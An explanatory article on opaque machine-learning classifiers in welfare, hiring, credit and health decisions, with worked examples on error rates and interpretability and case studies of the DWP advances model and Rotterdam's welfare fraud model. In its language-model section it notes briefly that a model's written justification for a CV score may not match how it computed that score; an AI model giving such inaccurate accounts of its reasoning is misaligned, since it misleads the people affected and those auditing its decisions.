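# Opaque machine learning classifiers in high-stakes decisions about people

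## How a classifier decides about a person

A classifier is a computer program that takes data about a case and returns a category, or a score that determines a category. A spam filter, for example, takes an email and returns "spam" or "not spam". Lenders, welfare offices, employers and courts use similar programs to help decide who gets a loan, whose claim an official checks, who gets an interview and who waits for trial at home. Many of these programs are built with machine learning, in which a procedure derives the rule for sorting people from records of past cases, so nobody writes the rule by hand. The person affected often cannot find out or understand why the classifier gave its result, a problem called opacity. Social scientists argue that opacity, together with claims of superior accuracy, lets institutions sort people without answering for it. Computer scientists have responded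 with methods for explaining results, models simple enough to read, and audits.

### Where institutions use classifiers, and what is at stake

Lenders score credit applicants by the estimated chance that they will fail to repay. Some courts in the United States give judges a score for the chance that a defendant will miss a hearing or face a new arrest. The Californian company Eightfold AI sells hiring software that rates applicants from 0 to 5 on how well they are likely to do a job, according to CNews' *Нейросети вносят людей в «черные списки»* (2026), a Russian report on a lawsuit by rejected applicants. The company denies their claims. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) scores requests for an advance on Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit, by the probability that the request is fraudulent. *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk*,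 by the campaign group Big Brother Watch, puts the number of people this model scores at around one million a year. DWP is also testing a model that helps pick existing Universal Credit claims for review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*.

A decision is high-stakes when a wrong one makes the person lose something important that is hard to get back, such as income, a job, a home or liberty. In *Code and Consequences*, a law review article on fraud detection in public benefits, Gilman (2026) lists bankruptcy, job loss and psychological trauma among the consequences for people agencies wrongly accused.

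The stakes depend on what the institution does with the score. DWP has another model that identifies child maintenance arrangements at risk of breaking down so that caseworkers can step in early. National Audit Office's *DWP is innovating to improve services for customers and value for taxpayers* reports DWP's estimate that this keeps an additional 715 cases a month out of arrears. A false alarm there presumably takes up little more than a caseworker's time. A false alarm over an advance delays money that someone has requested to cover bills due before their first benefit payment. DWP puts the median delay at one day for requests that an official goes on to approve, but a wrongful refusal would do the claimant much more harm.

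### From past cases to a score

DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a public record of December 2025, partially describes the advances model as a "supervised binary classification machine learning model". Binary means two categories, here "high risk of fraud" and everything else. Supervised means that the model learns from past cases whose outcome someone has recorded.

A classifier is trained on past cases, each consisting of a list of features and a target. A feature is one item of input data about a person, such as age or number of late payments. The target is the recorded outcome that the classifier learns to predict. For the advances model, the features describe the claim and the target comes from the outcomes of earlier advance requests, so the target may be a proxy for fraud rather than a direct measure of it.

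The model is a formula with adjustable numbers. A typical learning procedure starts with arbitrary numbers, computes a score for every past case, and compares each score with the target, which is 1 if the office recorded fraud and 0 if it did not. It then shifts the numbers a little in whatever direction shrinks the total gap, and repeats this until further shifts stop helping. Suppose the designers measure the gap as the squared difference between score and target, and 200 past claimants have identical features, of whom the office recorded 30 as fraudulent. The score that makes the total gap smallest for this group is 30/200, or 0.15. A score of this kind therefore describes a group. It is the share of similar past cases, as far as the model can distinguish them, in which someone recorded the outcome.

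Designers then test the model on cases that they kept out of training. In *Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2020) draw on over a hundred public-sector projects and warn that the standard way of splitting past cases for a test can let information from the future into training. Their example is a system that predicts which police officers are at risk of an incident such as unjustified use of force. A department decides whether an incident was unjustified long after it happens. If the designers train on the finished file, the model can use the later status of the case as a feature. It will then perform very well in the test but much worse in actual use, because the files are not yet finished when it makes its predictions.

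After training, the numbers stay fixed until someone retrains the model. When a new claim comes in, the formula turns its features into a score, and the office places the person in the category if the score is at or above a threshold. According to Counsel, a magazine for barristers, the advances model works this way, giving each claimant a risk score and flagging those above the threshold for staff.

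The threshold often depends on staffing. Amarasinghe and colleagues cite a mental health outreach programme with staff for only 200 people at a time, and a team of housing inspectors who could visit around 300 buildings a month. Such an agency ranks everyone by score and works down the list until its capacity runs out. The person ranked 250th for outreach gets no visit, but with the same score she would have had one if the programme had a few more staff.

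A person or an automated process then acts on the category. DWP sends high-risk requests to an employee, who looks at the available information and approves or declines them. The employee sees no risk rating and does not know that the model made the referral, and DWP mixes in requests from a control group to guard against bias. DWP stresses that a human always decides. This is true of the requests that the model refers, but according to the same record, the department also approves some requests automatically. DWP also distinguishes this review from a fraud investigation. In a written answer of October 2026, *Social Security Benefits* (UK Parliament, 2026), a minister said that the department does not use machine learning to refer claims directly for fraud investigation.

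Whether software or employers make hiring decisions is disputed. Applicants suing Workday, a large supplier of personnel software, say its tools screened them out automatically. Workday replies that its customers keep full control of hiring, according to The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*. In November 2026, the company asked the court not to let the applicants proceed as a group, arguing that they cannot show the tools were used against them in the same way, according to Hoff (2026) in *Workday Seeks To Unwind Collective In AI Hiring Bias Suit*.

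### An invented benefits office

DWP keeps the advances model's architecture and training data to itself. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, counted 17 fields of the public record from which DWP had withheld detail, apparently because it believes that the information could help fraudsters. An invented office has no such worries. Suppose it records three yes/no features about each recipient, with 1 for yes and 0 for no:

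- A: the person missed an appointment
- M: the person moved house in the past year
- I: the person has an irregular income

Training has produced the following formula, Model 1:

score = 0.05 + 0.10A + 0.05M + 0.40MI

The office investigates anyone whose score is 0.30 or above. A woman with all three features scores 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.40 = 0.60, so the office investigates her.

The last term multiplies M by I, so it is 0.40 when both features are present and zero otherwise. Irregular income therefore counts only together with a move. A recipient with an irregular income who has stayed at the same address gets exactly the score she would get with a regular one. With only three features it is possible to write out every kind of person that the model can distinguish:

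| Missed appointment (A) | Moved (M) | Irregular income (I) | Score | Investigated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 0.05 | no |
| no | no | yes | 0.05 | no |
| no | yes | no | 0.10 | no |
| yes | no | no | 0.15 | no |
| yes | no | yes | 0.15 | no |
| yes | yes | no | 0.20 | no |
| no | yes | yes | 0.50 | yes |
| yes | yes | yes | 0.60 | yes |

The table also shows that a missed appointment always raises the score but never changes what the office does at this threshold, which is easy to miss in the formula. If the office moved the threshold to 0.55, a missed appointment would determine the decision for everyone who had moved and had an irregular income. A real model may have hundreds of features and many thousands of adjustable numbers, and nobody can write out its table.

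### How often the classifier is wrong

A second invented case illustrates error rates. A different office uses a different classifier to check 10,000 recipients, 2% of whom commit fraud. The classifier catches 70% of the people committing fraud and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed fraud | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| Did not | 980 | 8,820 | 9,800 |
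| Total | 1,120 | 8,880 | 10,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all cases that the classifier gets right. Here it is 140 plus 8,820 out of 10,000, or 89.6%. A program that flagged nobody would be 98% accurate but catch no fraud, so accuracy is close to useless as a measure when the outcome is rare.

The 980 innocent people whom the classifier flags are false positives, and the 60 fraudsters whom it misses are false negatives. The false positive rate is 10%, or 980 of 9,800 innocent people. Of the 1,120 people flagged, 140 are fraudsters, so a flagged person has a 12.5% chance of being guilty. A false positive rate of 10% therefore does not mean that a flagged person is 90% likely to be guilty.

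The gap comes from the base rate, the share of people in the whole population who have the outcome, here 2%. There are 49 innocent recipients for every guilty one, so a small error rate among the innocent produces more flags than a high success rate among the guilty. If b is the base rate, t the share of guilty people whom the classifier catches and f the false positive rate, then

share of flags that are right = bt / (bt + (1 − b)f)

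If b were 20% instead of 2%, about 64% of the same classifier's flags would be correct. With b at 2%, the false positive rate would have to fall from 10% to about 1.4% for half of the flags to be correct.

The classifier is still useful to the office. Random checks would find fraud 2% of the time, while checks on the people it flags find fraud 12.5% of the time, over six times as often. Amarasinghe and colleagues make the same point about lead hazards in homes. If 5% of households have them, a model that is right about 30% of the homes it selects is a great improvement on random inspection, even though it is wrong about the other 70%. An unnecessary lead inspection wastes the inspector's time, but an unnecessary fraud investigation does more harm to an innocent claimant. The people an agency flags may therefore object to a success rate that the agency finds satisfactory.

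The table is hard to fill in for real systems. In *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, a letter to the committee's chair, Schofield (2025), then the department's permanent secretary, says that DWP has no programme of random checks to measure what proportion of advance requests are fraudulent, so the base rate is unknown. (The minister's answer of October 2026 puts benefit fraud overall at 2.2%, without specifying whether that is a share of people or of money.) Schofield adds that over three years officials turned down around 7,000 requests that the model had identified as high risk. Trendall works this out at about 2,300 a year, under 0.2% of the 1.4 million advances that DWP paid in 2024–25. But DWP does not disclose how widely it uses the model, and without the number of referrals we cannot calculate the share that were right, which is the figure that matters most to a flagged claimant.

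DWP's fairness assessment *Universal Credit Advances Model* (July 2025) claims that the model is 2.9 times more effective at identifying fraudulent advances than a random sample. The sample combines requests that the model rated low risk and high risk "in equal proportions". If that means half and half, the claim cannot be right as it stands, because the sample's fraud rate would be at least half the high-risk rate, and the ratio could not exceed 2. Perhaps DWP drew the same fraction of each group or reweighted the results, either of which would make the figure possible, but the assessment does not make clear which method it used.

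DWP counts a referral as correct when the official refuses payment. If an official refuses an honest claimant by mistake, DWP therefore counts a false positive as a correct referral.

Even on that measure, the model makes more errors for some groups than others. It referred claimants aged 55 to 65 at 2.8 times the rate of those aged 35 to 44, but its referrals of the older group were only 0.58 times as likely to end in refusal. It referred non-UK nationals at 2.27 times the rate of UK nationals, with about the same likelihood of refusal once referred. Per request, non-UK nationals were therefore more than twice as likely as UK nationals to be referred for review and then approved. DWP points out that fraudsters misrepresent their circumstances, so fraudulent requests may resemble honest ones from a particular group. It judged the concerns about discrimination minimal but decided to retrain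 the model.

### Three meanings of "why"

Suppose the woman who scored 0.60 under Model 1 asks why the office is investigating her. She may want to know how the model computed that score from her record. For Model 1, the sum given above is the complete answer, and she can check it by hand. If she has not moved house, she can see that the record is wrong and that the error matters.

She may instead be asking about the design, that is, why a move together with an irregular income adds 0.40 and why the office draws the line at 0.30. The formula doesn't contain the answers. Finding them would require looking at the past cases, what officials recorded as fraud in them, who chose these three features and why, and perhaps how many investigators the office employs.

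Or she may be asking whether the office is justified in investigating her. That depends on what the law permits, what an investigation will put her through, how often such flags are right, and whether moving house with an irregular income is a fair ground for suspecting anyone. Even if competent people built the model in good faith and the office did the sum correctly, the investigation might not be justified. It might also be justified for a reason unrelated to the model, such as a payslip that contradicts her claim.

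People want different things from explanations of classifiers, and the three questions help to distinguish these aims. Amarasinghe and colleagues list five uses: developers look for mistakes in the model, policymakers and regulators judge whether to trust it, officials decide whether to act on a particular flag, officials choose what kind of help to give, and affected people contest a result or learn what they could change. A developer who asks about the computation may discover a design fault, such as finding the later status of a case among the most heavily weighted features. An official deciding whether to act on a flag also starts from the computation, but she has to judge whether acting would be justified, and for that she needs to know things about the claimant that the model may never have received. A letter telling the woman that the office selected her because of "a missed appointment,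 a change of address and irregular income" would describe her record accurately without telling her that the missed appointment made no difference, or why the other two features should count against her.

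## Why the decision is hard to understand

The woman in the invented benefits office could check her score because the office had published its formula, she could do the arithmetic, and the formula was short. Real claimants usually lack at least one of these advantages. In *How the machine thinks*, the sociologist Burrell (2016) traces opacity to three sources: institutions keep their classifiers secret, most people can't read code, and machine learning optimises over far more dimensions at once than human reasoning can handle. A remedy for one of these may do nothing about the others.

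### Secrecy and lack of skill

Companies keep classifiers secret from competitors, and both companies and public bodies keep them secret to stop people from gaming them. DWP says it withholds details of its advances model to prevent gaming. In *The Black Box Society*, the law professor Pasquale (2015) describes several ways of keeping outsiders ignorant. Real secrecy puts up a barrier, such as a lock or a password. Legal secrecy obliges people who hold information to keep it confidential. Obfuscation buries the information, as when a firm answers an investigator's request with 30 million pages of documents. Pasquale calls the result opacity, which he defines as "remediable incomprehensibility".

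Pasquale calls opacity "remediable" because what outsiders can find out about a company depends largely on law, so changes in the law can let them find out more. He is replying to Alan Greenspan, the former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, who had called the workings of modern markets "unredeemably opaque", a view that would leave regulators with little to do.

The remedy for secrecy is disclosure, either to the public or, where people gaming the classifier is a serious worry, to an auditor who keeps the details confidential. That worry is sometimes justified. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) points out that borrowers can improve their debt ratio by requesting higher credit limits while keeping their spending the same, which makes them no better able to repay. Yet the credit scoring companies FICO and Experian publish guides to improving one's rating. A scoring company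 can evidently disclose some information and stay in business, even if the disclosure makes its scores somewhat less accurate.

People who can't understand a decision because they can't read code need either education or journalists and advisers who can read it for them. Education is slow, so an adviser is more useful to a claimant who has a month to appeal.

Even if the office publishes its code and the claimant finds an expert to read it, the expert will find only the learning procedure. The same few pages of code could produce a fraud model or a spam filter, depending on the data. The rule that classified the claimant is in the numbers that training produced, so the expert needs those too. Burrell examined two small models, of a kind that students build, to see what a reader learns from the numbers.

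### Inside a digit recogniser and a spam filter

Her digit recogniser is a neural network that takes an image of a handwritten digit and returns a number from 0 to 9. Between the image and the result it has 25 "hidden units". Each unit multiplies the brightness of every pixel by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function g. For an image 20 pixels square, with 400 brightness values x, the output of one unit is

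h = g(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₄₀₀x₄₀₀)

plus, usually, a constant inside the brackets. Ten output units then combine the 25 values of h in the same way, one for each digit, and the largest output determines the answer. Leaving out the constants, a network of this size has 400 × 25 + 25 × 10 = 10,250 weights.

A person explaining why a shape is an 8 would mention two closed loops, one on top of the other. Burrell displayed the weights of each hidden unit in a neural network as a picture showing which areas of the image the unit responds to. The pictures do not correspond to strokes that a person would name, such as loops or horizontal bars. Training adjusts the network to reduce the gap between its outputs and the correct answers, whether or not the units come to respond to such strokes.

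Training the network again on the same data produces different weights, because the procedure starts from different random numbers. "Unit 7" therefore has no stable meaning, and an expert who works out what it responds to in March may have to start again after the office retrains the network in June. The two networks may still classify identically. Reordering the 25 units along with their connections, for example, leaves every output the same, and there are more than 10²⁵ possible orders.

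The spam filter is much simpler. It has a list of 1,899 words and gives each a weight. If xᵢ is 1 when word i appears in an email and 0 when it does not, then

score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₈₉₉x₁₈₉₉

where b is a constant, and a high enough score means spam. There are no hidden units, and every weight belongs to a word that anyone can read. The word "our" has a weight of 0.50. "Nigeria" has a weight of about −0.002, so it counts very slightly towards an email being genuine, and it would take some 250 words with that weight to cancel a single "our".

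People recognise the Nigerian scam email, in which a stranger asks for help in moving a fortune, by its story, whereas the spam filter Burrell tested adds up scores for individual words. The filter classified one such email as spam but let it through after she removed the mentions of money and the word "please", although a human reader would still have recognised the scam at once.

She concludes that an explanation listing the few most heavily weighted words gives an incomplete understanding at best and false reassurance at worst. For example, suppose an email contains "our", with a weight of 0.50, and 100 other listed words with weights of −0.006 each. The small weights add up to −0.60, which outweighs "our", yet none of those words would appear in a list of the top ten. If the top ten are words that people would reasonably associate with spam, a reader may also wrongly assume that the filter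 recognises spam the way a person does.

Still, the filter is less opaque than the digit recogniser. A computer can print how much each word contributed to an email's score, and Burrell found out what mattered in her email by deleting parts of it and running the filter again. Some of the explanation algorithms discussed later automate such tests. It remains unclear why training gave "our" so much weight and "Nigeria" almost none. Burrell considers other remedies for this kind of opacity, such as using models with fewer features, testing whether the results are fair without having to explain them, and keeping machine learning out of some critical decisions.

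### Following the whole, its parts or its training

A model can be readable in one respect and obscure in another. Lipton calls a model "simulatable" if a person can take the input and the weights and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. The benefits office's Model 1 easily meets this definition. The spam filter is a borderline case, because scoring a short email takes perhaps 60 additions, but nobody can keep 1,899 weights in mind. Lipton notes the same split in decision trees, which sort cases through a series of yes/no questions. A tree may have thousands of branches, while any one person's case passes through only ten. Those ten are enough for a claimant who wants to check her own result, but an auditor looking for unfair branches needs the whole tree.

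A model is "decomposable" if each input, weight and calculation has a meaning that a person can grasp. The spam filter seems to qualify, but Lipton warns that a weight can look meaningful and mislead. His example is flu vaccination, whose weight in a model of flu risk may be positive or negative depending on which other features the model has. Some invented figures show how this happens:

| | Vaccinated | Caught flu | Not vaccinated | Caught flu |
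|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 800 | 80 (10%) | 200 | 40 (20%) |
| Young | 200 | 4 (2%) | 800 | 32 (4%) |
| All | 1,000 | 84 (8.4%) | 1,000 | 72 (7.2%) |

A feature's weight can be misleading when the model lacks a related feature. Suppose vaccination halves the risk of flu in both young and old people, but most vaccinated people are old, and old people catch flu more often. A model without age as a feature could then give vaccination a positive weight, as if it raised the risk, and adding age would make the weight negative. A benefits office whose model gives "moved house" a weight of +0.05 has the same problem, because the weight may reflect something the office never recorded.

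Lipton uses "algorithmic transparency" to mean understanding the training procedure. For linear models such as the spam filter, mathematicians can prove that training will settle on a unique solution. They have no such proof for deep neural networks, and cannot guarantee in advance that training will work on a new problem. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which cites Lipton, instead uses the term to mean that the mathematical process from input to output is open to scrutiny. A neural network with published weights could arguably meet that definition but not Lipton's, so a buyer whose supplier promises algorithmic transparency should ask which one the supplier means.

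Lipton concludes that no type of model is interpretable by nature. A linear model with enough features, or a deep enough decision tree, can be less transparent than a compact neural network. He also observes that humans have none of these forms of transparency. A writer on the academic blog Crooked Timber (2026) similarly argues that people have long studied natural, psychological and social processes without being able to see what happened between the start and the end, including much of what goes on in their own brains.

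### Opaque to whom

The philosopher Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, gives a definition that many later writers start from. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements at that time. It is essentially opaque to that person if the kind of being they are makes it impossible for them to know all of those elements. Humphreys had in mind scientific simulations, in which the computer performs so many steps so quickly that no person or group could in practice reproduce them.

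A classifier's opacity is therefore relative to a person and a time. DWP's advances model can be opaque to a claimant and much less so to the staff who built it. Opacity also depends on which elements count as relevant. Humphreys mentions a long-standing dispute over whether users of a scientific instrument must know what happens inside it to trust its reading. *Deep opacity in AI* (Müller, 2025) quotes the philosophers Durán and Formanek, who narrow the definition to the steps of the justification. By that standard, a decision could be opaque to a claimant who follows every multiplication but does not know why the office treats a change of address as a reason for suspicion.

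*Explaining Epistemic Opacity* (Alvarado, 2021) argues that some of the opacity in machine learning does not arise from the limits of the person trying to understand it. If so, more skill would not remove it. *Opacity thought through* defines a method as opaque to the extent that people find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. Almost no real classifier is fully transparent and few are completely opaque, so a definition that treats opacity as a matter of degree is more useful for comparing them.

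Essential opacity may still be "remediable" in Pasquale's sense. Disclosure will not help if no human being can check the steps, but an institution chooses to use a model with that many steps. Pasquale noticed that financiers had responded to disclosure rules with ever more complicated transactions. He concluded that regulators should sometimes limit complexity itself, because a transaction that nobody can explain to outsiders "may well be too complex to be allowed to exist". The same reasoning applies to a lender or a benefits office, though its force depends on how much accuracy a simpler model would lose. If the loss is very small, the institution can hardly claim that opacity was unavoidable.

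Müller classifies opacity by who does not understand how the system reached its result. Under "shallow" opacity, the affected person does not know, but the institution knows or could find out. A bank that tells an applicant "the system has decided" may be in this position, and if so could give reasons. Under "standard" opacity, the experts cannot explain the result either. A rejected applicant can therefore usefully ask whether anyone at the bank can find out why the application was rejected.

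"Deep" opacity is a different problem, which concerns the data. Suppose a claimant asks whether her file could reveal that she is ill. The office can say what its present methods extract from the file, but not what a future method might extract or what combining the file with another dataset might reveal. Even an office using Model 1, which anyone can read, would face this problem. Müller's main concern is consent, since nobody can give informed consent to uses of data that nobody can foresee. He describes a partial solution called differential privacy, in which analysts add calibrated random noise so that published results do not expose any individual's data. This protects people in statistics, but it is of limited help to an office that must keep an accurate file on a named claimant.

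### When the classifier is a language model

A large language model is a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. An employer can give one a CV and the instruction "rate this applicant from 0 to 5", and a benefits office can do the same with a case file. The instruction only partly explains the rating, though its plain English may make the system look easier to understand than a spam filter. If the instruction is to prefer "stable employment", for example, whether two years of caring for a parent counts against someone depends on the model's billions of weights.

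A language model also has no fixed list of inputs. Model 1 could distinguish eight kinds of people, and the spam filter used a set list of words, but a language model's rating may depend on a hobby, a college or the order of two sentences. The score is also harder to interpret. Unlike a model trained on an office's own past cases, a general language model may not have learned from the outcomes of any of the firm's hires, so a score of 3 may not describe any group of past applicants. The model can also write a paragraph justifying the 3, but that paragraph may not match how it computed the score.

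Some researchers try to work out what happens inside a model. As with the 25 hidden units, this is difficult because a single unit in a language model often responds to many unrelated things. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton et al., 2024) describes one way around this. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic trained a second network to re-express the activity in the middle of the model Claude 3 Sonnet as a combination of a few patterns drawn from millions. Many of these patterns matched something a person could name, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers strengthened that pattern, the model mentioned the bridge in answers about other subjects, which is good evidence that the pattern plays a part in producing the text.

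In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), also at Anthropic, went on to trace sequences of steps in a later model. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated a pattern for Texas before answering "Austin". When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for California, the answer became "Sacramento". They report that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only part of the computation. Those prompts were mostly short, whereas a CV runs to hundreds of words.

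Karvonen and Marks (2025) come closest to testing a real decision in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They had language models screen CVs and found that adding realistic details, such as a description of the company, produced differences of up to 12% in interview rates by race or gender, in favour of Black and female candidates. In models with available weights, they found and neutralised directions of internal activity that tracked race and gender, which reduced the differences to below 2.5%. An auditor could use this method to test for an influence she already suspects, but it would not give a rejected applicant all the reasons for her rating.

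In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, a paper mainly about military uses, Wood and Rebera (2026) distinguish systems that people could understand in principle but not in practice from systems that nobody is in a position to understand. They place language models in both groups. Their claim about practice is well supported. As they point out, developers may retrain a model within months or weeks, before anyone has finished reviewing the previous version. Their claim that nobody is in a position to understand these models is harder to sustain, because the results above show that researchers have already recovered some of the steps, and Wood and Rebera offer no evidence of their own about what lies inside the models.

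Methods of this kind also require access to the model's internal activity. An employer that rents a language model over the internet usually doesn't have this access. It can test how the ratings change when it alters a CV, but it has to rely on the supplier for any information about what happens inside the model.

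## How people are turned into data a classifier can use

A classifier works from a person's record, so facts that nobody recorded cannot affect the result. In the invented benefits office, Model 1 had only three yes/no features for each recipient. Before training began, people had to choose those features and decide what would count as a missed appointment. Such decisions limit what a classifier can find, however good its training.

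### What a standard record keeps and leaves out

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott writes about legibility, the simplified, standard form in which an administration records people so that it can count and act on them. Most of his examples predate computers. Where many villagers share a name and each district has its own measure of grain, a tax collector depends on local people to tell him who owes what. Once the state imposes fixed surnames, standard measures and a map with one owner for each plot, an official can work out the tax without ever seeing the village.

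The map also leaves things out. One family might have the right to plant a field, while their neighbours could gather what was left after the harvest and graze animals there in winter. A register with a single column for the owner cannot record the neighbours' rights, and since courts and tax offices go by the register, the neighbours may lose those rights in practice. Scott accepts that states need such records, for example to control an epidemic. He also reproduces a map from 1941 on which the statistics office of occupied Amsterdam marked where the city's Jews lived. He mainly objects to officials who mistake the record for a complete account of people's lives and have the power to make people fit it.

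In *Sorting Things Out* (1999), Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star study the categories people are sorted into. Under apartheid, South African officials assigned every person to a race, which determined where they could live and whom they could marry. Officials sometimes assigned members of one family to different races. Bowker and Star use the word "torque" for the strain on a person whose life conflicts with their official category. They also study residual categories such as "other", which group people who may have nothing in common except that the designers did not plan for them.

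In *Classification Situations* (2013), the sociologists Marion Fourcade and Kieran Healy describe how credit scoring changed American lending. Before scoring, lenders mostly decided whether to accept or refuse an applicant. Scores let them accept many more people and charge them different prices, so a person's score came to affect what she paid for a house or a car. Fourcade and Healy argue that such scores influence people's chances in life much as class does. Yet because the lender computes the score from the borrower's own payments, a bad score looks deserved.

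### Choices made before training

Designers first need past cases with known outcomes, which institutions usually have for only some people. A lender knows whether its borrowers repaid, but not whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. If its staff always turned down people from one district, no training procedure can reveal from the lender's files that many of them were good risks.

A classifier also can't distinguish between people whose recorded features are the same. Model 1 gives the same score to a woman who missed an appointment because she was in hospital and to one who forgot, since the office records only that they did not come. Adding the reason as a feature would let the model distinguish them, if caseworkers recorded it reliably.

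The choice of target matters even more, because training and testing both treat the target as the right answer. Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers and colleagues documented the best-known mistake in choosing a target in *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (2019). American hospitals were using a commercial score to choose patients for a programme that gave extra help to people with complex health needs. The target was each patient's medical spending, which seems a reasonable stand-in for need because caring for sick people costs more. The designers had left race out of the features.

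The researchers used the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital to compare patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, where the hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients. The health system spent about $1,800 less a year per Black patient than per white patient with the same number of illnesses, partly because Black patients had worse access to care. The score predicted spending about equally well for both groups, so testing it only against spending would not have revealed the disparity in illness.

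Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained new models on the same features with different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-scoring group when the target was spending and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. They then worked with the manufacturer on a target that combined health and spending, which reduced their measure of bias by 84%. Illness is a better target here, but it also comes from records, and a patient who cannot get to a doctor has few recorded conditions.

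Somebody also has to label each past case with the value of the target. This is a problem for DWP's advances model, because DWP treats an official's refusal as proof that a referral was right. Sometimes the categories themselves are in doubt, as *Dead Zone of Accountability* (Kou, Calacci and Lin, 2025) argues about research that claims to infer sexual orientation from faces.

### The Rotterdam welfare model

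All of these choices are visible in a model that the Dutch city of Rotterdam used to select welfare recipients for investigation. The consultancy Accenture helped build it. Journalists at Lighthouse Reports obtained the model and published their findings with WIRED in March 2023. They say the city used it from 2017, but the city's own review, Gemeente Rotterdam's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA) Rapportage* (2023), gives 2018.

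The version in use in 2020 and 2021 had 315 features. Some came from caseworkers' impressions, such as comments on a person's appearance or how well she coped with pressure. Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023) also mentions the length of someone's last romantic relationship, how often they had emailed the city and whether they played sports. A caseworker might note a client's low self-esteem to get her help, and the note would count in her fraud score.

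The features below are a selection from a list that *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025) took from an alderman's letter of August 2021. The numbers show each feature's importance in the model relative to that of age.

| Feature | Importance (age = 100) | Did the city drop it in 2021? |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 100 | no |
| Days since the city set a Dutch language requirement | 15.15 | yes |
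| Days excused from job-seeking for medical reasons | 13.82 | yes |
| Length of current relationship | 12.44 | no |
| Mother's age at first childbirth | 11.17 | no |
| Number of children | 10.85 | no |
| Being a woman | 9.90 | yes |
| Psychological problems that hinder work | 7.33 | yes |

Van Schie and colleagues point out that the list omits how much benefit a person had received and whether she met the legal conditions for it. Almost none of the features has a direct causal link to fraud. The researchers infer from the list that the model gave the highest risk scores to migrant women who had become mothers young and had many children. The list alone cannot establish this, because an importance figure does not show whether a feature raises or lowers the score. Determining that required running the model.

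The model consisted of 500 decision trees, each with up to nine yes/no questions. Training added the trees one at a time, each correcting some of the errors of those before it. A recipient's answers led to one number in each tree, and the program combined the 500 numbers into a score between 0 and 1. A person can follow a single tree of this size, but the whole model may contain up to 4,500 questions.

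The target was whether an earlier investigation had ended in "yes fraud" or "no fraud". "Yes fraud" included unintentional breaches of the rules, so a recipient who had misunderstood a form could have the same label as someone who had hidden a salary. The city has described the target more cautiously, saying that the model estimates the risk that something is wrong with a benefit and does not detect fraud, according to an official answer published by the Tweede Kamer (2021), the lower house of the Dutch parliament.

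About half of the people in the training data had the label "yes fraud", but when the city investigated recipients at random, it found a breach in only about 21% of cases. The model's scores are therefore too high if read as probabilities. If the inflated share of fraud labels were the only distortion, a score of 0.50 would correspond to a 21% chance of a breach. The city used the scores only to rank people, and inflating everyone's odds equally would leave the ranking unchanged.

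However, the way the city had chosen people for investigation could change the ranking. Some past cases came from random checks, others from anonymous tips or themed investigations, such as one of all young men on welfare in a neighbourhood. Suppose men and women break the rules equally often, and investigators find a breach in 60% of cases that start with a tip and 30% of themed cases. If 80% of the women in the files came from tips and 20% from themed investigations, and the reverse was true of the men, then 54% of the women and 36% of the men would be labelled "yes fraud". A model trained on these files would treat being a woman as a sign of fraud. Lighthouse Reports could not establish which groups, if any, this affected in Rotterdam.

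The training data contained only 52 welfare recipients under 27. This age group made up 6.93% of the city's welfare population, so a representative set would have contained about 880. Age was by far the model's most important feature, and the model gave young people higher scores based on these few examples.

### What the journalists found by running the model

To isolate the effect of gender, the journalists made two copies of the training data, changed everyone in one copy to a man and everyone in the other to a woman, and scored both. They did the same for other features. Among the real men and women in the data, women scored 0.01 higher on average. When only gender changed, the gap was almost 0.02, so other differences between the men and women had offset part of gender's effect.

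Parents were about 1.7 times as common in the highest-scoring tenth as in the training data overall. When the journalists changed the data to make everyone a parent of one child, that figure fell to 1.09, so most of the excess came from features that tend to go with parenthood. Language had a larger effect. Giving everyone poor Dutch made them about 2.2 times as likely to reach the high-risk group as giving everyone good Dutch. When the journalists changed many features together, a migrant mother's profile was more than five times as likely to be in the high-risk group as a single Dutch man's.

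Some results came from gaps in the records. The city stored the language a person spoke as a number, and many recipients had the code 0. People with this code were over-represented among the high scores, but officials admitted that they did not understand what it meant. The code is a residual category of the kind that Bowker and Star describe, although nobody could say which cases it was meant to cover. Caseworkers also left fields such as "attitude" blank more often for people with poor Dutch, and the blank slightly raised the score for the profile of a migrant man.

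These tests show how the model treated people, but not whether it was wrong more often about some groups than others. The journalists would have needed the outcomes of the investigations to check that, and the city withheld them on privacy grounds. Some of the altered records may describe very rare kinds of people, such as a parent over 60 with a small child. The journalists repeated the tests on artificial data and got mostly similar results.

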